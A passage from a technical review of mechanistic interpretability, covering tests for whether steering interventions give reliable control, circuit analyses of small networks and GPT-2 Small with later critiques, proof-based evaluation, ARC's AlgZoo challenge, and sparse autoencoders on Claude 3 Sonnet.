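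Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each score with the score of an equal number of randomly chosen components. They set no universal pass marks and concede that any threshold may be arbitrary. In practice, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. They say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

### Further tests for control

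High scores on these dimensions show that a component matters, but not that an operator can use it to set a behaviour to a chosen level. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say that when an explanation is meant to change a model's output, the intervention should have the predicted effect, work in other settings, leave unrelated behaviours alone, and do better than standard methods such as prompting. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the effect should persist. The tests below are this report's synthesis of these requirements and findings from studies of steering. The requirement for separate tests on long agent runs, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, is also part of that synthesis.

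Researchers should predict the direction and size of an effect before they test it on new inputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. The size matters as much as the direction. If every prediction is five times too large, predictions and results correlate perfectly, but an operator who relies on the predictions gets a fifth of the intended change.

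An operator also needs to know how the effect changes as the intervention gets stronger. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering towards a personality trait worked best at low to moderate strengths. At higher strengths the trait faded, and the text became less coherent across the whole range. For an either-or behaviour, the response need not be gradual. In Galeone and colleagues' formatting experiment, the unwanted marks appeared every time below a strength of 2.5 and never above 3.5. That intervention is usable because the range in which the behaviour switches is known.

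The right steering strength can change with the setting. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured whole response curves in ordinary chat and in an agent with simulated tools. In one experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, the strength that produced half the full effect fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent. At one strength the effect was ten times as large in the agent as in chat, and at another it was smaller. Measuring at a single strength would therefore have been misleading about how well the steering transferred.

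Strong interventions can push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports departures from normal activations across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. A basic precaution is to compare edited activations with ordinary ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on Gemma 3 left the activation vector at 0.91 to 1.10 times its original length, which is within the range of 0.90 to 1.11 found when comparing the lengths of ordinary activations.

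Staying close to normal activations does not guarantee that an intervention uses the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added artificial pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an intervention, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions depended on them. Two common measures of distance from natural activations failed to identify those interventions. On a pronoun task, their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because the interventions that depended on the artificial pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

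Liu and Chen's alternative holds each neuron in the layers after the edit within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range (AUROC 0.82 or higher), but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one grammar task, in a search that deliberately avoided the directions most likely to carry the information.

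*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures side effects across 18 datasets using "entanglement", the square root of the average squared change on everything except the target. For the control effects of 0.10 and 0.05 in the refusal example, entanglement is √((0.10² + 0.05²)/2), or about 0.08. It is useful alongside specificity, which can look good merely because the main effect is large. The range of tests has to be wide because, in the paper's results, steering against hallucination also moved models' political answers, by anything from 25 per cent to the right to 28 per cent to the left.

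Fixed benchmarks detect only the side effects that somebody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) instead looks for systematic differences in the text that models write before and after an intervention. In one case, scores on standard personality tests changed by only about 0.015 on average, but the search confirmed an average of 41 differences on a single group of prompts. One modified model began producing promotional content and occasional hate speech.

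**Stability.** The same intervention should work across seeds, paraphrases and versions of the model. Averages can hide failures here too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) found steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant share of inputs. The effects were also weaker under unfamiliar instructions. Researchers should test new model versions separately because developers keep training their models. Orgad and colleagues want findings to carry over without researchers having to rediscover them each time. An easy and reliable way to find the mechanism again would probably serve a developer nearly as well.

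**Rare cases and long runs.** A situation that arises once in 1,000 prompts will appear only about once in a random sample of that size, so researchers have to seek out rare cases. Small failure rates also add up over long tasks. If an intervention works 99 per cent of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it will work throughout a 100-step run only about 37 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, because one mistake may cause another or a later step may correct it. Only tests on whole runs can show which happens.

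**Gain over simpler methods.** Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability methods should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning on the same measures, not only with one another. An intervention that only matches a good prompt may still give real control, but it gives developers little reason to do the extra work and is no evidence that understanding the model's internals improved control.

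### Statistical guarantees

All these tests produce estimates, and researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to bound the error even then. The researcher first specifies a population of inputs X, a population of interventions I, and a score Y between 0 and 1 for each trial. The quantity to estimate is the average score over both populations:

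θ = E[Y(X, I)]

If the researcher fixes the number of trials n beforehand, the measured average will, with probability 1 − δ, lie within this distance of θ:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 2,000 trials and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.03. This margin no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable, because each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's simplest remedy spreads the permitted error δ over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin to 0.07. A more efficient method places imaginary bets against each possible value of θ and rules out a value when the bets against it win enough. This method gives a narrower margin when scores vary little from trial to trial. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small, its margin after 2,000 trials was about 0.005.

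That experiment used sentences like the one about Mary and John. Asiaee corrupted the prompt, then restored the activations of between 3 and 13 attention heads, which recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the model's normal score. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 95 per cent for the 13-head circuit after 357 trials and for the 3-head circuit after 840. Researchers therefore cannot use a certificate to determine which circuit is the mechanism, as Asiaee acknowledges.

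The guarantee also applies only to the stated populations. One simplified model of a network that recognises handwritten digits agreed with the original in 99 per cent of trials when each internal value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and in 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

Researchers can sample suspected failures more often and still estimate the original average, provided they give less weight to the trials this makes more likely. This helps with rare cases, but the certified quantity is still an average, so a certified score of 0.95 is compatible with complete failure in 5 per cent of trials. In the GPT-2 experiment, a patch that pushed the answer the wrong way would have scored 0, the same as a patch that did nothing. To certify control, a researcher could instead score each trial as a success or failure, counting side effects and wrong-way effects as failures.

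### Trying to prove the claim wrong

A precise estimate can still measure the wrong thing. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a test of whether an intervention's effect depends on the specific information it is supposed to change. The experiments gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the share of answers with that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned the expert when they then explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produced the explanation still used the cue.

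To find out, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to the cue and measured how much editing it changed the start of the explanation. The control was a direction from the same fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, so that it carried no information about which option the expert had named. If θ is the effect of the real direction and θ₀ that of the scrambled one, then

R = |θ₀| / |θ|

is the share of the effect that the procedure produces without this information. A claim passes if it meets three conditions:

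- The 95 per cent interval for θ excludes zero.
- The upper end of the interval for R is below 0.50.
- The interval for θ₀ lies within ±0.10, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue in the prompt itself.

Eftekharizadeh fixed these conditions and the choice of layer in advance, then analysed each held-out test set once.

The largest effect appeared in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The fitted direction reconstructed about 95 per cent of the variation in activations between cues, and editing it had a clearly larger effect than editing a random direction with similar geometry. But editing the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so the claim failed. It would have passed if the random direction had been the only control.

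Eftekharizadeh later tested Llama 3.2 1B, which passed with one type of edit. A separate check showed that the real direction had changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as the random one, so the larger edit could explain the larger effect. With another type of edit, the same model had shown a positive effect on the data used for design choices that disappeared on the test set.

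Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, a failed test means only that the claim is "not established", because the model may use the cue by a route that nobody tested. Passing is necessary to establish the claim, but not sufficient. The rules also set no minimum size for the real effect. The effect that passed was about 0.05 per cent of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, which is far too small for practical control. With effects this small, the third condition excluded nothing.

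### A graded scale

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence that a sparse autoencoder feature controls a task as weak, moderate or strong. A few selected successes are weak evidence. Improvement over a baseline is moderate evidence if researchers also check other abilities. Strong evidence requires matched comparisons and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence. The scale below combines the tests above and extends this grading to five levels, each of which includes the requirements of those before it.

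| Level | What researchers have shown | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An intervention changed an output | The change occurred on some prompts | Another edit of the same size might do as much |
| 2. The effect is specific to the edit | On held-out inputs, the edit beats random and scrambled edits of equal size | The effect may be tiny or hard to predict |
| 3. The effect is predictable | Forecasts of its direction and size hold on new inputs over a known range of strengths | It may damage other behaviours or fail in other settings |
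| 4. Control is selective and stable | Side effects stay below a limit set beforehand, and the effect survives new seeds, paraphrases and model versions | It may fail in rare cases, in long runs or under attack |
| 5. Control is reliable in deployment | Failures stay below a stated rate in real use, including rare cases, long agent runs and attempts to defeat the control | Conditions of use may change |

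The levels describe only how well an intervention controls a behaviour, so an intervention might reach level 5 by a route that the unmodified model never takes. To show causal control in the full sense, researchers must also identify the mechanism through tests of necessity, sufficiency and the pathway. At any level, showing that an intervention works better than prompting or fine-tuning requires a separate comparison.

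Galeone and colleagues' formatting direction comes close to level 2. It worked on all their test queries, and none of 100 random directions of equal size did the same, but the queries were all simple arithmetic. Basu and colleagues' correction of missed hazards stays at level 1 when applied weakly, because it fixed 5 of the 79 misses while a random direction of the same strength fixed 7. The Llama 3.2 3B result belongs at level 1 because a direction with scrambled labels had most of the same effect.

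## Controlled studies: small networks explained in full

Such standards are easiest to meet in small networks, where researchers can inspect every weight, run every possible input and repeat the training many times. The first results below are several years old, but they are still the usual examples of a complete explanation.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was "a b =", and nothing indicated that the tokens stood for numbers. Its training data covered 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

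The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on all others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned by then.

They found that it treats each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as the angle wa, stored as a cosine and a sine, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP blocks then combine the two using standard trigonometric identities:

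cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 14, the sum 55 + 71 goes like this:

1. Each unit is 14/113 of a turn. Ignoring whole turns, 55 lies at 293.1° and 71 at 286.7°.
2. The cosine and sine are 0.392 and −0.920 for 55, and 0.288 and −0.958 for 71.
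3. The first identity gives 0.113 − 0.881 = −0.768. The second gives −0.640. Together they mark the angle 219.8°.
4. The number 13 also lies at 219.8°, so it scores cos(0°) = 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 14, are 44.6° away and score 0.71.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer, 13, from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the numbers 5 and 21 each score 0.998, against 1 for 13, because they are eight units away and eight units make 112/113 of a turn. So the network adds the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5.0, while 5 and 21 score 1.4, and 12 and 14 score −2.0.

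Nanda and colleagues first supported this account with evidence from the weights and activations. The network's initial number vectors had sizeable components at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used 5 of those. The output weights read ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted functions of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation along these directions.

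The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network used these directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP activations halved the loss, and removing those ten made the network do worse than guessing. The mechanism was therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the network's predictions, which is true of few mechanisms in larger models.

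Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to follow the mechanism as it formed during training, by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The mechanism grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy on those pairs jumped afterwards, as the training procedure's penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The researchers had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

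Even this account is approximate. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fitted the other 79 less well. Loss also improved when researchers deleted the parts of the network they had not explained, so those parts were affecting the network's output, and the explanation describes a cleaner network than the real one.

One network's solution also does not establish how others work. Nanda and colleagues got broadly consistent results with other random seeds, depths and moduli. But *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn modular addition by one of two algorithms, which they named "Clock" and "Pizza".

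### Induction heads

In a network with two layers of attention, a head in the second layer can use information written by a head in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021. It continues repeated patterns, so after A B C A B it raises the probability of C.

The mechanism starts in the first layer with a previous-token head. From each position, this head attends to the position before and writes the identity of that token into the residual stream:

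| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Preceding token, written by the first layer | none | A | B | C | A |

The model predicts the next token at position 5, where the current token is B. The induction head, in the second layer, compares this B with the bottom row of the table. The match is at position 3, so the head attends there and copies that position's token, C, to the output. Without the first head, the induction head could not find the match, because position 3 would hold no information about the token before it.

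The procedure works whatever A, B and C are, so researchers can test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. These heads form during training at the same time as the model suddenly gets better at picking up patterns from its prompt.

Induction heads can serve another purpose in larger models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them in GPT-2 Small among the components that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", these heads attended to the word after the first "John", as expected. Predicting that word, "went", would be useless here. Later heads instead used the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name had occurred twice. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer. Researchers who recognise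 a familiar component in a larger model can therefore make a good guess about what it does, but they still have to test that guess.

### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

The sentences about Mary and John became the field's standard test case, usually called indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. They attributed this simple algorithm to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

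| Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn later heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
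| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which is activation patching restricted to chosen connections. They took the replacement activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. They then checked the supposed role of each class of head. For instance, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

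Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether the circuit could do the task alone. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They scored the result by the logit difference, which is the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit averaged 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness, its share of the full model's score, was 87 per cent.

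The researchers acknowledged gaps in their explanation. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over. This kind of compensation is called the hydra effect.

They also devised a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's normal score, closer than the full circuit, although removing random heads easily showed that it was incomplete. High faithfulness is therefore poor evidence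 that a circuit is complete.

The circuit also omits the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. The model could usually still do the task when any one MLP block after the first was removed, but not when all of them were. The 26 heads explain how information about names moves through the model, but leave much of the surrounding computation unexplained.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while a control sentence about John lowered the share to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

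### Later tests of the circuit

Later researchers first questioned the faithfulness score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes, such as cutting connections between heads instead of whole heads, or using activations from another sentence instead of averages. Some versions gave scores above 100 per cent and others below 0. The version that best matched the published description of the circuit had a median well above 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence.

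Miller and colleagues tested three automatic search methods on tiny transformers compiled from written programs, whose true circuits were therefore known. The methods seemed to fail at first, but recovered the circuits perfectly once the search and the reference answer used the same kind of ablation. The kind of ablation also determines what an experiment tests. In a task where the model must choose between names, setting activations to zero also removes whatever makes it output a name at all, while replacing them with averages leaves that in place and tests only how the model chooses.

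Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) challenged the algorithm itself in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using sentences in which both names occur twice, so that discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. GPT-2 Small still got about 89 per cent of them right. The circuit did even better, with a logit difference 1.29 times the model's, and 2.59 times when "Mary" occurred three times.

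Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. The ablation had cut every input to the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", which is always the wrong answer. The circuit could therefore suppress only "John". In the intact model, a key head divided its attention between "John" and the repeated "Mary". When the researchers searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads, with some extra connections, so the list of heads generalized to them better than the description of what the heads compute.

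In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) questioned whether there is a single circuit to find. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could do the task with everything else set to zero, and penalised each new set for overlapping with earlier ones. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues infer that the model has many real mechanisms for the task.

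The results allow another reading. When the first set was removed from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though about 93 per cent of the second set remained. So the second set works alone but not when the rest of the model, apart from the first set, is also on, which is odd for an independent mechanism. The search chose from some 32,500 connections and may have assembled routes that the intact model does not use. On either reading, showing that a set of connections can do the task in isolation does not identify the mechanism the model naturally uses.

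The model's mistakes give a sharper test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared four circuits for this task with GPT-2 Small, sentence by sentence, replacing the ablated parts with averages. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the sentences it got right, but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. On the rest of these, the circuits gave the correct answer. Three of the circuits came from automatic methods designed to match the model's output, whether or not it was correct.

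Some of this gap could arise because the model makes its mistakes on close calls, where any disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared wrong answers with equally close right ones, and a gap remained for every circuit on this task. They also located some of the missing computation. Adding 63 combinations of head and position to Wang and colleagues' circuit raised its agreement on 225 new errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size had a smaller effect.

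The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. On a set of science questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. This is directly relevant to Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases, because the circuits account for a model's successes much better than its failures.

Closing the gap can require many more connections. According to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a circuit for this task needed 512 connections to reach 70 per cent faithfulness in a normally trained model, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent. In a version trained to withstand adversarial inputs, 2,000 connections were enough for 95 per cent. How compact an explanation can be therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the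 task.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

All these scores are averages over sentences and ablations that researchers chose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a test without this weakness, in which a researcher uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof and a bound closer to the true accuracy.

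A researcher can always prove a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running all of them, but that proof is as long as possible and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, a one-line proof can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that is shorter than running every input and guarantees an accuracy above 0. The researcher has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover, so they cannot get a good guarantee by averaging over the parts that are hard to explain.

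Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. They work by attending more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copying whatever they attend to.

To avoid running all 16.8 million possible inputs, the researchers proved that a network of this type must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, each with at most three distinct values. Shorter proofs also used the explanation of attention. They treated attention as a single pattern, in which larger numbers receive more attention, plus a remainder with a calculable upper limit.

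| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but the loss was smaller when the proofs used a better understanding of the network. The guarantee in the last row fell to 34.9 per cent, for about the same amount of computation, without a refinement that exploits how little some components vary. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention was close to a single pattern. This is good evidence that accurate explanations get better results under this method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason, as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

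The obstacle is noise, meaning that each part of a network differs slightly from its simplified description. In practice these differences mostly don't accumulate, but a proof cannot assume this without justification. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, the problem would get worse with every layer.

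Progress since then has been modest. Later researchers wrote proofs for networks that had learned generalisations of modular addition, but still had to construct each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate this with crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that describe many layers with one set of features. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories and obtained a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

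Much of the error came from multiple features acting on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron. A modified training procedure raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the activations.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a different kind of guarantee, that an attention mechanism found on one input persists when the input changes slightly. Its certificates for successive layers reached four layers deep in a synthetic transformer. These methods are still far from a proof about a production model.

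### Tiny networks that nobody has explained

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers had seriously tried to understand had 432 parameters, and they had failed.

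Besides describing the algorithm, an explanation that meets ARC's standard must let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs and counting the errors. ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding. The number of coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained or that must be checked directly, measured in bits, should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

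ARC met this standard in the smallest of its three worked examples, a network with ten parameters that picks out the smaller of two numbers. The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads the numbers one at a time and updates a small internal state. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of several regions of the input plane. In most regions the formula always gives the right answer, but in two it weights the numbers almost equally, to within about 1 part in 2,048. From this ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The explanation used about 40 bits, plausibly as many as training had.

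This approach checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to keep the work manageable. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC studied it with the usual methods of mechanistic interpretability and made some progress. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others track the largest with a different number excluded. Comparing such values is a sensible way to find the second-largest number.

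ARC's researchers could describe five neurons this way, but most of the other eleven had too many connections to analyse. They used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. They do not count the hand-built network as an explanation, because it does not account for the trained network's own neurons or predict which 4.7 per cent of cases the trained network gets wrong. As with the circuits for GPT-2 Small, they had a good account of how to do the task but a much poorer one of the trained network's errors.

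The modular addition network has more than 220,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the 432-parameter network that ARC failed to explain, so size is evidently not what makes a network hard to explain. Modular addition has an exact mathematical structure, and the trained network's solution follows it closely. The 432-parameter network seems to have learned a messier solution. The well-known successes partly reflect the selection of tasks with neat solutions, so they don't show that toy models are solved and that the only remaining problem is scale.

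ARC concludes that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand these networks, since language models can easily do the tasks in the collection. It thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

Defenders of the field can argue that few applications need an explanation this complete, which is fair when the goal is to change one known behaviour. Nanda and colleagues could switch off modular addition by removing ten directions, without accounting for every neuron, and ARC says its own approach is perhaps not best described as "interpretability". The argument is weaker when the goal is assurance about failures too rare to appear in testing, which is one use ARC has in mind for its estimates.

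## Measurements at scale: learned features and computation graphs

Researchers usually study a commercial language model by training a second network, because they cannot analyze the model frequency by frequency, the way Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network trained on modular addition. The second network rewrites the model's activations in units that a person may be able to label. Researchers can then measure how much of the activations these units reproduce, and trace how the units affect one another on a particular prompt.

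### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector x as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model:

f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

The first line gives the strength of feature i. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all the constants to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

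loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity to keep most features at zero for any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers label the features afterwards, mostly by reading the texts on which each one is most active. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train a simple probe instead, but an autoencoder may reveal concepts that nobody thought of.

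The penalty makes the description sparse, but it also understates the strength of the concepts that remain. Suppose x contains one concept with strength v, along a direction of length one that overlaps with no other. The loss is then (v − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = v − λ/2, or at f = 0 if v is less than λ/2. With λ = 5, a concept of strength 10 is recorded as 7.5, and a concept of strength 2 is recorded as 0.

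Later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, combined such thresholds with a penalty on the number of active features instead of on their total strength.

To measure how much an autoencoder misses, researchers calculate the fraction of variance unexplained:

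FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean of x‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction. A value of 1 means that the autoencoder does no better than giving the average activation every time. This measure treats all errors of the same size alike, although an error that later layers are sensitive to does more harm. So researchers also put x̂ into the running model in place of x, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. They often convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

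loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L is the model's loss, or prediction error, and L_ablated is the loss when researchers remove the activations. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and inserting the autoencoder raises it to 2.3. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 8.0, the autoencoder recovers 95 per cent. If researchers instead replace the activations with their averages, and this gives a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder recovers 90 per cent.

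Unexplained variance and damage to the model's predictions can rank autoencoders differently. In Gemma Scope 2, autoencoders for the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but they consistently damaged the model's predictions more. A plausible reason is that the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, while an MLP output carries those of only one block. McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

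### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet eight months later. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The training loss fell predictably with more computing power, which helped the researchers plan the largest run.

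Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. One responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and monuments. To test labels like this one, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all fitted the labels well.

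The researchers had chosen these four features because their meanings were straightforward. The test also checks only that the concept is present when the feature is active, so a bridge feature could pass even if it were inactive in half the texts that mention the bridge. Some of the other features were for deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

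Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, 2 per cent of the features in the smallest autoencoder were dead, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million live features. Amodei's figure of over 30 million seems to include the dead ones. Without them, the share of his billion concepts falls from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. A few of the dead features may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

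### Open feature sets

Anthropic kept Claude 3 Sonnet's weights private, so outside researchers depend on features for open models. Several companies have released large sets.

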